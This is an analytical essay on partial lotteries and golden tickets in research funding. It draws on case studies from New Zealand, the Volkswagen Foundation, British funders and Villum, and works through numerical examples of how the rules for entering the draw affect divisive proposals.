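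Any lottery with a sharp threshold has a related problem. If a score of 3.5 gets a proposal into the pool and 3.4 does not, a small change in one reviewer's score can move its chance of funding from zero to one in three, even though lotteries are supposed to make such small differences matter less. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) tested this on real conference reviews and found that changing a single review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points under either MERIT or the Swiss rule.

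They suggest that a proposal's chance of funding rise gradually with its score. To calculate the chances, the funder multiplies each proposal's average score by a slope and adds the same constant to every result, treating anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. It picks the constant so that the chances add up to the number of awards. For example, four proposals compete for two awards and score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6, their chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

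The slope limits how much one reviewer can affect a proposal's chance of funding. With three reviewers and a slope of 2, a reviewer who changes a score by 0.1 moves the average by 0.033, so no proposal's chance can change by more than about 7 percentage points. A steeper slope comes closer to ordinary ranking, and a flatter one to a full lottery.

This method also uses more of the information in the scores, since a proposal with a slightly better score gets slightly better odds. But every lottery that Feliciani and colleagues knew of in 2024 used the simpler method of giving all the proposals in its pool the same chance.

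## What happened when New Zealand, the Volkswagen Foundation and Britain tried lotteries?

SNSF draws lots for so few awards that the draws probably have no visible effect on who gets money. New Zealand's health research agency, the Volkswagen Foundation and two British funders gave chance a larger role, at least in their formal rules.

### Explorer Grants in New Zealand

The Health Research Council (HRC), New Zealand's main public funder of health research, has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants since 2013. Each grant is worth up to NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000 in 2020) for up to two years, and the scheme accounts for about 2% of HRC's spending. The grants are for potentially transformative ideas that don't yet have the data an ordinary grant requires. HRC thought it might be difficult, or even inappropriate, to score such ideas against each other.

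Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe how New Zealand's lottery worked in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Researchers submitted anonymous six-page applications. Three panel members read each one and voted yes or no on whether the idea was both potentially transformative and viable. Applications with at least two yes votes entered the lottery. Staff then gave each of these a random number in Excel and funded them in order until the money ran out.

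This rule would suit the hidden-goals proposal, since the theorist couldn't keep it out of the pool by voting no if the other two reviewers voted yes. HRC also tells panel members that a transformative idea may be hard to accept.

| Year | Applications | Approved by the panel | Funded | Chance of funding once approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
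| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 | 63% |

The panel's yes-or-no decisions settled most Explorer Grant applications, so the draw mattered much less than the scheme's reputation suggests. Over the seven years, the panel turned down 308 of 394 applications, and 30 lost in the draw. In 2016 and 2018, HRC funded every application the panel approved, so chance played no part. After the first year, an application the panel approved had a 77% chance of funding.

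HRC also emailed all 325 applicants to ask what they thought of the lottery, and 126 replied. Of these, 63% found the draw acceptable for Explorer Grants, 25% did not, and the rest were unsure. They were almost evenly split on using draws for other grants, with 40% for and 37% against. Several said a draw was fair only if the panel had first narrowed the field to applications of equal merit. Ten wanted funders to pick the standouts directly and draw lots for the rest. Three-quarters said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on the application.

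Among applicants who already knew their result, 78% of winners found the draw acceptable, compared with 44% of those the panel had declined. Only five people who had lost in the draw replied, and three found it acceptable for Explorer Grants, but none wanted it for anything else.

Winners were also far more likely to reply, so the 63% is probably too high. If applicants who didn't reply felt the same way as those who replied and got the same result, overall support would be about 55%. The 2019 applicants answered before they knew the outcome, and 37 of the 50 who replied (74%) accepted the draw. So most applicants seem to accept a lottery beforehand, and some change their minds when they don't get the money.

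The scheme still runs. In its 2026 round, seven projects at one university won just over NZ$1 million in total, according to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026). Under the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), applications must now also be likely to advance Māori health. Reviewers vote online and no longer meet to discuss split cases, and they give applicants no feedback.

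HRC has also narrowed what it will fund. It gives priority to research that, for example, improves healthcare delivery or could lead to a commercial product, and it excludes basic research on biological mechanisms unless the applicants can show how it would improve health. These restrictions don't fit well with a scheme meant to support untested ideas with unpredictable results. HRC's governing council approves the final list and takes government priorities into account. If it rejected a project that had won the draw, applicants would have less reason to trust the lottery.

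### The lottery drum at the Volkswagen Foundation

The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" program offered up to €120,000 for bold ideas in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering. Applicants sent an anonymous outline of at most 1,000 words. As many as 704 applied in one round, and the foundation could fund only 2% or 3% of them. Its jury of about ten people couldn't cover every field. Some proposals had no strong advocate on the jury, and others were so controversial that the jury could hardly decide on them.

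In 2017 the foundation added a draw. Walsweer, in *Give Chance a Chance*, gives the numbers for that first round:

1. The foundation received 594 applications, and staff shortlisted 119.
2. An eight-member jury chose 17 for direct funding. One of these got through on a "wild card", which let a single juror overrule the others.
3. The jury rejected 34 of the shortlisted applications as unsuitable.
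4. The other 85, including the 17 the jury had already chosen, went into a lottery drum.
5. The foundation drew 17 from the drum. Five of them were already jury picks, so it funded 29 projects in total.

Including the jury's picks in the lottery made the drawn projects a random sample of everything the jury considered fundable, which the foundation could then compare with the jury's favorites. The drawback was that, on average, three or four of the 17 draws would go to projects that already had funding.

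The foundation had also doubled the number of awards in advance, so the lottery took no awards away from the jury's favorites. A public agency with a fixed budget usually can't do this, so each project it funds by lottery replaces one that a panel would have picked. Jurors might be less willing to accept that kind of lottery.

The foundation hired two evaluators, Dagmar Simon and Martina Röbbecke, to study the new procedure. Knoke summarizes their findings in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. Before 2017, women submitted about one in six of the funded proposals. With the lottery, they submitted one in four, which matched their share of applicants.

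The evaluators think women's share rose because the draw gave a better chance to early-career researchers, more of whom are women. The jury saw no names, so jurors probably weren't knowingly marking women down. More likely, senior researchers write outlines that juries prefer, and the draw removes that advantage. This corrects a bias if the senior researchers' ideas were only better presented, but not if the ideas were actually better, and the change in women's share doesn't show which is true.

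Ulrike Bischler, who ran the program, points out that less experienced jurors may also bias decisions by going along with senior colleagues instead of arguing for their own choice. A draw isn't affected by this. Of the grantees surveyed, 88% thought the procedure avoided conflicts of interest and unconscious bias, and 84% thought it encouraged risky applications. But everyone in that survey had won a grant, and the New Zealand results suggest that winners like lotteries more than other applicants do.

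Sixty percent of projects led to publications in both the group chosen by the jury and the group drawn by lottery, and the two groups had similar numbers of patents. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, a summary of a talk Bischler gave in 2025, adds that later funding and careers were similar. Bischler concludes that the lottery increased diversity without lowering quality.

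The jury's favorites apparently did no better than a random sample of the fundable proposals, which fits the evidence that panels are poor at ranking strong proposals. But the comparison is too small to rule out a real difference. The foundation planned four rounds with a draw, which would give each group roughly 70 projects. With groups that size, equal publication rates of 60% are still consistent with a true gap of up to about 16 percentage points in either direction.

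Publishing something is also a weak measure of success for a program that was looking for breakthroughs, because one major discovery in either group would matter more than a few extra papers. Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023) note in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* ("Should lotteries partly replace funding decisions?") that few studies have examined what lottery schemes achieve, and they use "Experiment!" to design a more rigorous test.

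"Experiment!" ended after its 2020–21 round, by which time the planned lottery rounds were complete. Dissatisfaction with the lottery was probably not the reason, since jurors who had doubts at first came to favor it and, as DORA reports, no applicants complained. At a conference the foundation held in December 2022, however, some researchers who study peer review argued that scientific quality must always decide who gets funding and that draws risk making the choice arbitrary.

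Simon also doubts that every funder's lottery grants would be received as well as Volkswagen's. Grantees' universities didn't care whether a Volkswagen grant had come from the jury or the lottery, but she attributes this to the foundation's prestige. People might value lottery grants from a lesser-known funder less.

### Larger grants at Britain's environment council

The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) used a draw for much larger, more ordinary grants. In 2023 it merged two of its main schemes into Pushing the Frontiers, which now supports projects costing up to £950,000. Panels sorted proposals into bands. NERC funded the top band directly and could draw lots in the second, where proposals were still highly competitive.

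NERC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* compared about 600 applications from 2023 and 2024 with about as many from 2020 to 2022, before the change. It examined whether some groups of applicants were less likely to win funding than others.

White applicants' success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than that of applicants of other ethnicities in the older schemes, and about 9 points higher in the new one. The gaps between men and women, and between applicants with and without a declared disability, also narrowed. None of these improvements was statistically significant. Applicants from ethnic minorities won only about five awards in each period, so one or two different decisions would have changed the ethnicity gap considerably.

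Luck also accounted for about 3 points of the 7-point improvement in NERC's ethnic gap. The analysts calculated that a typical draw from the same pool would have left a gap of about 12 points. NERC changed other parts of its process at the same time, and any of those changes could account for some of the remaining 4 points.

A draw in the second band can't do much about bias, because the panel has already sorted the proposals into bands. Suppose two groups each submit 100 equally good proposals. Biased reviewers put 10 from the first group and 5 from the second in the top band, and then 20 and 15 in the second band. The funder has money for 22 awards.

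| How the funder chooses | Awards to first group | Awards to second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds the top band; a biased panel picks 7 from the second band | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Funds the top band; draws 7 from the second band | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Draws all 22 from both bands | 13.2 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

The awards in the last two rows are averages over many draws. The draw stops the panel from adding more bias, but the second group still has fewer proposals in the pool. A wider draw helps more, though it can't help proposals that the reviewers put in neither band. UKRI similarly found in NERC's data that even a draw among all fundable proposals could not have reduced the gaps by much. Many universities had also decided internally which proposals to submit, which no draw at NERC could undo.

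UKRI's analysts still see a case for the draw because it costs very little, it saves panels from ranking proposals near the cut-off, and a small effect could add up over many grants. Their argument seems reasonable, but it is more modest than the promise of removing bias.

NERC has since dropped the draw from this scheme. In the last round under the old rules, which closed in January 2026, UKRI still allowed random allocation between equally scored applications. The new call, NERC's *Pushing the frontiers of environmental research* (2026), has no deadline, uses expert reviews followed by a panel, and doesn't mention a draw. NERC says in *Pushing the frontiers of environmental science 2026* that it wanted to let people apply at any time, spread out the workload and match the rest of UKRI. It doesn't cite any problem with the lottery.

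### A wider draw at the British Academy

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, leaves much more to chance. Its Small Research Grants are worth up to £10,000. Since 2022 the Academy's fellows have judged only whether an application is good enough, and every application that passes enters the draw. About 60% pass. According to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*, the Academy funds 27% of applications, so one that passes has about a 45% chance of winning.

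The first results looked impressive. In the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023), applicants from Black, Asian and other minority backgrounds made up 27% of winners, up from 18%. The Academy warned that later rounds might turn out differently. Its figures after about three years are in the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025):

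| Applicants' background | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |

Asian and Black applicants both won a larger share of the awards after the lottery was introduced, but only because they submitted a larger share of the applications. Asian applicants' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the change. For Black applicants the difference stayed at one point. The lottery may have encouraged more people from these groups to apply, but there is little sign that it made selection more even. Since the draw treats everyone in the pool equally, any gap that persists over many rounds probably comes from the fellows' judgments about who qualifies for the draw.

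There is better evidence that the lottery changed who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme's applicants with those of two other Academy fellowships, before and after the lottery began. The comparison helps separate the lottery's effect from general trends in who seeks Academy funding. They found about 500 additional applicants a year and a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond, who works for the Academy, thinks the scheme now attracts people who used to rule themselves out.

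Davies and Ingram's *Sceptics and champions* describes a small trial at the University of Leeds, where six proposals entered a draw for one award. Of the twelve applicants who answered a questionnaire, three said the draw had affected their decision to apply, and all three said it had put them off. The university also planned to repeat the draw if the result favored a privileged group, which shows how hard it can be to commit to accepting a random result.

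The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028. The scheme was still taking applications in late 2025, with results due by April 2026, according to the Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025).

### The Metascience Unit's verdict

In June 2025 the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that tests ways of funding research, reviewed its own simulations and trials of partial randomization. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to call the method highly effective. One reason, according to Wonkhe's summary, is that reviewers still have to decide which proposals enter the draw, and those decisions have their own problems. NERC's results support this.

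The second reason is weaker. It is that when two proposals score 0.2 points apart, the higher-scoring one may still be better, and a funder that ignores this gap might as well ignore a gap of one point or ten. But a funder can work out which gaps are too small to matter, as SNSF does with its ranking model, and draw lots only over those.

The unit was more enthusiastic about distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. In the unit's trial, this shortened the decision process by about three months. UKRI has promised to use it more widely, and NERC has adopted it for Exploring the Frontiers, which funds early-stage, risky ideas and previously used a lottery. Under the rules in NERC (2026), each lead applicant reviews between six and ten proposals, and an algorithm assigns the proposals so that reviewers can't improve their own chances by marking others down. The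 first reviews are due in January 2027.

Supporters of lotteries reply that it is too early to judge. Margot Finn, a vice president of the British Academy, points out that its grants last up to two years, so a three-year trial couldn't show what the research achieved. The FEBS Network's *Focal randomisation in grant allocation*, which summarizes case studies from four funders, reports that applicants, reviewers and the public have generally accepted lotteries, but that researchers need more evidence. The Academy's chief executive has said that unsuccessful applicants find rejection easier to accept under a lottery, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

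Supporters can also argue that "highly effective" is the wrong standard for something that takes so little effort. If drawing lots saves a panel an afternoon of arguing over near-identical proposals and does no harm, a funder has a good enough reason to do it. But New Zealand and the Volkswagen Foundation adopted lotteries to find unusual ideas that ordinary review might miss. To justify lotteries on those grounds, they would need to show that the ideas they funded were more original or led to more important discoveries. The results published so far mostly cover who won, what applicants thought of the process, and whether the winners published anything.

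## Can a lottery help a proposal that the first screening rejects?

A lottery can only fund proposals that enter the draw. In New Zealand and at the Volkswagen Foundation, most applications did not reach it. DORA (2025) describes a first screening in which the foundation's program directors check applications for eligibility and fit with the program. So whether a lottery helps an unusual idea depends mostly on how the funder chooses which proposals enter the draw.

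Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is best. Proposal A gets 7, 7, 7, 6 and 7, for an average of 6.8. Proposal B divides the reviewers and gets 9, 9, 4, 3 and 4, for an average of 5.8. The funder has money for 20 awards and chooses them by lottery from the proposals that reach a screening threshold. If the threshold is 6.5 and 40 proposals reach it, A has a 50% chance of funding and B has none. If the funder lowers the threshold to 5.5 and 100 proposals reach it, A and B each have a 20% chance.

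The lower threshold also lets in many weaker proposals. Say 6 of the 60 newcomers are divisive like B, and reviewers agree that the other 54 are mediocre. On average, 12 awards now move from the original 40 proposals to the newcomers, leaving the original 40 with 8. Of the 12 that move, 10.8 go to mediocre proposals and 1.2 to divisive ones.

Lowering the threshold could still be worthwhile. If a mediocre project is worth 70% as much as a typical project scoring above 6.5, the funder loses the equivalent of 3.2 good projects. To make up for this, a divisive project would have to be worth about 3.7 times as much as a typical good one. A funder looking for breakthroughs may believe that, but a lower threshold is an inefficient way to reach proposals like B.

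### Other ways into the pool

The funder could use a different entry rule. The table compares five rules, assuming 200 applications, 50 of which have a definite flaw. Each of the six divisive proposals has two 9s and three scores below 5, and no mediocre proposal has two 9s.

| A proposal enters the pool if | Pool | A's chance | B's chance | Average awards to the six divisive proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
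| its average is at least 6.5 | 40 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| its average is at least 5.5 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 1.2 |
| its average is at least 5.5 and most reviewers vote yes (a score of 5 or more) | 94 | 21% | 0% | 0 |
| its average is at least 6.5, or two reviewers give it a 9 | 46 | 43% | 43% | 2.6 |
| reviewers find no definite flaw | 150 | 13% | 13% | 0.8 |

B does worse under a majority vote than under an average because a vote doesn't record how strongly reviewers feel. B's two 9s become two yes votes, which lose to three no votes. New Zealand's rule requires two yes votes out of three, so a proposal can pass with one opponent but not with two. The result also depends on what reviewers are asked, since a reviewer who gives B a 4 for overall quality might still agree that it is viable and potentially transformative.

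Letting strong support count on its own helps B most and costs A only 7 percentage points. The danger is that some reviewers are too generous. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of giving a mediocre proposal a 9, then 41% of mediocre proposals will get at least one 9 from five reviewers, but only 8% will get two. Requiring two 9s would therefore add about four mediocre proposals to the pool and leave B with a 40% chance. If one 9 were enough, about 22 would get in and B's chance would fall to 29%. (A golden ticket handles this problem differently, by limiting how often a reviewer can use it.)

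The last rule resembles a design that the philosopher of science Shahar Avin suggests in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018). Reviewers sort short proposals into four groups: known high merit, known medium merit, known low merit and unknown merit. The funder pays for the first group directly, draws lots among the medium and unknown groups, and rejects only work of known low merit. This screening is still demanding, because Avin expects it to reject 50 to 60% of proposals and fund about 10% directly.

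The "unknown" group is the useful part for a proposal like B. A reviewer might give a 4 because they have seen the approach fail before or because they have no idea whether it will work, and averaging the scores hides the difference. Avin would also have the funder tell rejected applicants which past projects the reviewers relied on, which would make it harder to reject a proposal merely because it is unfamiliar.

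Reviewers may not want to use the unknown group, though. *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from CoARA, a coalition for research assessment reform, warns that evaluators find it hard to admit they can't identify the best proposals. Avin adds that radically novel work can look incomprehensible or incompetent at first. Someone still has to decide what counts as a flaw. The theorist who reviewed the hidden-goals proposal thinks we may learn nothing about natural goals from planted ones. If the funder treats that as an open question rather than a flaw, the proposal enters the draw instead of being rejected.

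Avin would address the worry about weak work by monitoring the winners, with annual reports and occasional visits to laboratories. That should catch people who take the money and do nothing, but it won't improve a poor idea.

Avin reports an argument against having any threshold from Goodwin, who has written about lotteries and justice. Candidates just below the threshold may be as good as those just above it, so it should move down a little. The same reasoning applies to each new threshold until everyone is in the draw, with better odds for better scores. Avin prefers a limited pool for practical reasons but doesn't rule out a full lottery.

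### What a bypass leaves in the pool

Many funders also let the top-ranked proposals bypass the draw, which makes things worse for B. Suppose the funder gives 10 of its 20 awards directly to the proposals with the highest averages and draws the other 10 from the rest of the pool. With a threshold of 6.5, the draw chooses among the proposals ranked 11th to 40th. Most reviewers quite liked these proposals, and none of them is divisive. The lottery then spreads money among conventional projects, which may be fair but adds little variety.

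With a threshold of 5.5, B gets into the draw, but 90 proposals compete for 10 awards, so its chance is 11% instead of 20%. Together, the six divisive proposals win an average of 0.7 awards.

Feliciani and colleagues describe the combination as a way to protect excellent proposals from bad luck while giving a chance to risky ones that some reviewers dislike. But risky proposals get that chance only if they pass the screening and the bypass leaves enough money for the draw. Avin's design partly protects the money for the draw. If proposals of known high merit would use up the whole budget, the funder pays for only some of them, chosen by lot, and keeps the rest of the money for proposals of unknown merit.

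### Simulations of exploration

The main theoretical case for lotteries as a way to find new ideas comes from computer models of how scientists explore a field. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* models a field as a hilly landscape. Each spot is a possible project, nearby spots are similar projects, and the height of a spot is the value of its result. Scientists work on a project for two to seven years and then try to move to the best neighboring spot. Each year, the funder chooses among scientists whose grants have ended and newcomers who start at random spots, and funds about one in five. After 50 simulated years, the model adds up the value of all completed projects.

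Reviewers in the model can judge a project only if it is within two steps of something already tried. Avin justifies this short range with the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which scores dropped sharply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature.

The simulation compares several ways to choose:

- Peer review funds the best projects that reviewers can judge and rejects all the others.
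- A full lottery draws from all candidates.
- A mixed scheme, which Avin calls triage, gives half the money to the best projects that reviewers can judge and draws lots for the other half among those they can't.
- An imaginary perfect funder knows the true value of every project.

On large landscapes, with at least 10,000 possible projects, the full lottery clearly did better than peer review. In a version where each big discovery made similar projects less valuable and opened up a new area elsewhere, the lottery and the mixed scheme did about as well as the perfect funder. The mixed scheme still beat peer review when Avin let reviewers see four or five steps.

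Avin's results support letting B into the pool because it is strange, but they give little support to a lottery with a threshold of 6.5. Real funders mostly draw from projects that reviewers have already approved, while Avin's full lottery has no screening and the mixed scheme draws only from projects that reviewers cannot judge. Avin did not simulate a draw limited to projects that reviewers can judge. In this model, such a draw would reach the unexplored parts of the landscape only gradually, because reviewers can judge a new area only after somebody has worked close to it.

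The model also leaves out most of the disadvantages of a low threshold. All its scientists are equally able and every project succeeds, so a lottery can fund an unimportant topic but never a badly designed study. Avin says nobody should base policy directly on one idealized model.

Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, questions another assumption in Avin's model, that newcomers with unrelated ideas replace the scientists who lose the draw. Much of the lottery's advantage could come from this constant supply of new ideas. But most new researchers train in existing laboratories and start out on work similar to their supervisors'.

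Sakamoto used a model to compare a lottery with baseline funding, in which every scientist gets a small, steady amount without competing. Scientists in the model left only after a period without any research, and Sakamoto varied how many newcomers came from outside the field. Baseline funding did much better when few newcomers came from outside, but the lottery did slightly better when many did. Steady funding gave scientists in unpromising areas time to reach a more promising one, while under the lottery their funding usually ran out first.

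Baseline funding also avoids the screening problem, because B wouldn't need approval from five reviewers. But the amounts may be too small. Sakamoto assumes that half the money buys half the research, but acknowledges that a very small grant might not pay for any. The hidden-goals team could probably train a few models on a small allowance, but not run the full blind test.

Neither model includes divisive proposals, because the reviewers never disagree. The simulation by Feliciani and colleagues doesn't include them either, because it gives each proposal a single panel score. B would score 5.8 there, the same as a proposal that all five reviewers found mediocre.

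Real review data could show whether divisive proposals get into lotteries, but no funder seems to have published how widely reviewers' scores varied for the proposals in its draw. Feliciani and colleagues ask funders to share their panel evaluations with researchers. New Zealand could provide simpler data by reporting how many of the 86 applications its panels approved between 2013 and 2019 had a split vote. If nearly all the votes were unanimous, its lottery was mostly choosing among proposals that no panel member opposed.

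### Do applicants write bolder proposals?

Supporters of lotteries can reply that a lottery could change which proposals researchers submit. If researchers know that the last step is a draw, they may stop writing proposals to please a panel and send in ideas they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Even a strict screening would then have more unusual work to choose from.

A lottery can also encourage applicants to play safe. Suppose an applicant can write a safe proposal that is certain to score 6.8, or a bold one with a 30% chance of scoring 8 and a 70% chance of scoring 5. If the funder ranks proposals and the cut-off is 7.2, the safe one never wins and the bold one wins 30% of the time. If the funder instead draws lots among all proposals scoring above 6.5, and each has a 50% chance, the safe one wins 50% of the time and the bold one 15%, because a proposal that scores 8 has no better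 chance in the draw than one that scores 6.8. With a threshold of 4.5, both versions would always enter the draw, so writing the bold one would not reduce the applicant's chance of winning.

There is little direct evidence. Liu and colleagues asked applicants to New Zealand's scheme whether the possibility of a draw had affected how they approached or wrote their application, and 69% said no, 25% said yes and the rest were unsure. Those who said yes didn't necessarily propose bolder ideas. One applicant who had changed approach described focusing on the "transformative" criterion, knowing that the panel wouldn't rank proposals. The scheme asks for transformative ideas anyway, so applicants might have been just as bold without a lottery.

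The most encouraging results come from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program, which gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* summarizes an evaluation of the program by the consultancy Technopolis. The fund's scientific board first checks anonymous applications for plausibility and risk. An international jury then decides which are fundable, and a draw helps decide which of those get money.

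In interviews, researchers said they felt more comfortable proposing speculative ideas than in ordinary applications, where they tried to make their projects look free of risk. A large majority of applicants surveyed thought their project might well not go as planned, and about a quarter of the winners later said they had missed their original objectives. Citations also varied more among the funded projects than among projects with the fund's ordinary grants, as one would expect from riskier work.

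All this is hard to attribute to the lottery alone. The program also asks for risky research, hides applicants' names, offers small grants and tells everyone in advance that failure is acceptable. Any of these could make people bolder, and the assurance about failure seems at least as likely to do so as the lottery.

Vingre attributes one change to the lottery. Compared with the fund's ordinary grants, past citations mattered less for winning, while signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work in applicants' publications mattered more. A draw could explain the weaker influence of citations because it is random. For the same reason, it can remove a panel's preference for conventional work but can't create a preference for novel work. If applicants with more novel work had better odds than everyone else, the board and the jury must have favored them during screening.

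Thomas and colleagues found that the British Academy's lottery changed who applied, but did not examine whether the new applicants proposed different kinds of research. A funder that has kept its old applications could check this by asking reviewers to rate the novelty of proposals from before and after it introduced a lottery, without telling them which are which.

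## What does a golden ticket let one reviewer do, and does it work?

A lottery gives every proposal in its pool the same chance, even if two reviewers think proposal B is brilliant. A golden ticket lets either of them act on that opinion. The reviewer can use the ticket only to rescue a proposal, not to block one, although the Good Science Project, a US science policy group, quotes an early description of it as a "veto".

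### The rules a funder has to choose

The Villum Foundation (Villum Fonden), a private Danish funder, lets each reviewer in its Villum Experiment program cast one "decisive vote". The program supports unconventional ideas in the technical and natural sciences. According to the foundation's review sheet, reviewers may use the vote only for an application that is "truly extraordinary" and must include a written comment (Villum Fonden, 2022).

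Using a golden ticket is optional, so a reviewer who finds no proposal worth championing doesn't have to pick one. But *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) points out that reviewers may not use their tickets because they don't want to risk their reputation on one project in front of colleagues.

A ticket's effect also depends on when reviewers use it. Feliciani calls a ticket "postal" if reviewers use it while reading alone, before hearing other reviewers' views. Nobody can talk them out of their choice, but they may waste the ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. With a "panel" ticket, reviewers choose during or after the discussion. They know which of their favorites need the ticket to win, but may decide not to use it on a proposal after hearing that everyone else dislikes it.

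The funder also has to decide whether anyone can refuse a ticket, because a ticket that a program officer can refuse is only a strong recommendation. Villum only "strives to grant" the applications that receive one. In the final screening described in Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), foundation staff and a working group check applicants' CVs and can disqualify an application. NSF's original idea was stronger. Under the plan described in Science|Business' *US National Science Foundation looks to shake up funding with ‘Golden Ticket’* (2023), a reviewer could overrule program officers as well as other panelists.

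### One champion or a majority

Suppose five reviewers read a proposal and each independently has a 10% chance of championing it. The chance that at least one champions it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), but the chance that a majority do is only 0.9%, so a funder that requires a majority of champions will almost never fund it.

The same calculation applies to a bad proposal, so a single 9 would also be a weak entry rule for a lottery. Limiting each reviewer to one ticket lowers the 41%, but also the chance of rescuing B.

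Suppose 25 reviewers share the 200 applications from the earlier example. Each application gets five reviews, so each reviewer reads 40. Each reviewer loves four of the applications they read, and two of application B's five reviewers love it.

| What a proposal needs in order to win | B's chance | A mediocre proposal's chance |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of its reviewers love it | 0% | 0.9% |
| One reviewer loves it, and tickets are unlimited | 100% | 41% |
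| One reviewer spends a single ticket on it, choosing at random among four favorites | 44% | 12% |
| The same, but reviewers know that two of their four favorites will win anyway | 75% | 23% |

In the third row, each of B's two supporters has a one in four chance of choosing it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/4)², or 44%. For a mediocre proposal, each of the five reviewers has a 10% chance of loving it and, if they do, a one in four chance of choosing it. Each reviewer therefore has a 2.5% chance of choosing it, and the chance that at least one does is 12%.

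Scarcity therefore lowers the mediocre proposal's chances more than B's. But the earlier example had 54 mediocre proposals and only six divisive ones, so the tickets would rescue about 6.4 mediocre projects and 2.6 divisive ones. If a mediocre project is again worth 70% as much as a typical good one, and the other tickets make no difference to quality, a divisive project would have to be worth about 1.7 times as much as a typical good one for the funder to break even. Under the lottery with a lowered threshold, it had to be worth 3.7 times as much.

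The last row shows what changes if reviewers use their tickets after the discussion. They no longer waste tickets on proposals that would probably win anyway, so both chances rise by similar proportions. Using tickets later has more effect on who wins, but it doesn't improve selection unless reviewers also correct their mistakes during the discussion.

The funder in the example also can't honor every ticket, because its 25 reviewers each hold one and it can afford only 20 awards. It would have to give tickets to only some reviewers or cap the number it honors.

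Real reviewers wouldn't choose at random. If they save their tickets for the most unusual proposal they love, B does better than in the table. But the calculation also assumes that reviewers form their opinions independently. If they all dislike novelty, an unusual proposal may have no champion to use a ticket on it.

### The Danish experience

Villum Fonden (2025) argues that consensus panels may exclude ideas that seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance". Its Experiment program, which began in 2017, offers up to DKK 2 million (about US$300,000) for up to two years. Three reviewers rate each application without knowing who wrote it, according to Villum Fonden, and they don't meet to discuss it. A reviewer who uses a golden ticket therefore overrides an average of scores rather than a panel's agreed view.

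The program's terms of reference, Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment* (2024), describe four sub-panels of three to seven reviewers. In a sub-panel of seven, only three members rate each application. If exactly one of the seven would love an application, and the foundation assigned reviewers at random, that person would have a 43% chance of reading it.

Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment* reports one round with 305 applications, 51 grants and 21 reviewers holding one ticket each. With three ratings per application, the average reviewer had about 44 to read. The tickets could have gone to at most 7% of applications and decided at most 21 of the 51 grants. They probably decided fewer, because some would have gone to applications that would have been funded on their scores anyway.

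The foundation's announcement doesn't say how many of the 51 winners needed a ticket or how the other two reviewers had scored them. Science|Business reports that Villum found a "sizable proportion" of its grants would not have been awarded under a consensus system, but gives no number. Even a precise number would not separate the effect of tickets from the effects of anonymous applications and having no panel meeting.

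Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, seem to contradict that report. They studied 2,041 Villum applications from 2017 to 2021 and write that ranked, aggregated scores alone determined funding. If that were literally true, tickets would have decided nothing. More likely they are simplifying, since the foundation's own review sheet has a box for the decisive vote and their subject is the gap between men's and women's success rates. (They found a small gap, concentrated in the life sciences, which disappeared after they adjusted for factors such as field and experience.)

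Recipients like the program. In a survey, they said they could never have tested their ideas without the grant, according to a report by the Niels Bohr Institute, a physics institute in Copenhagen. The foundation also paid for an independent evaluation, Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, which examines, among other things, how far the program generates original research. The foundation expected results in 2024.

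Researchers have also interviewed 24 recipients about whether the grants encourage risk-taking, according to Aarhus University. Science|Business reports that Andreas Kjær Stage and Ea Høg Utoft, who wrote the resulting study, think this kind of funding might lead to better outcomes and greater job satisfaction. But small, flexible grants based on anonymous ideas could produce those benefits without tickets. To isolate the ticket's effect, researchers would have to compare projects that won only because of a ticket with projects that won on their scores.

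### Do ticket projects turn out better?

Feliciani notes that tickets change so few awards that a funder would need many years to collect enough cases for that comparison. Suppose 5% of ordinary projects and 10% of ticket projects lead to a major discovery. A funder would need about 435 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At ten ticket projects a year, that would take more than forty years, and the funder would then have to wait to see whether the last projects led to discoveries.

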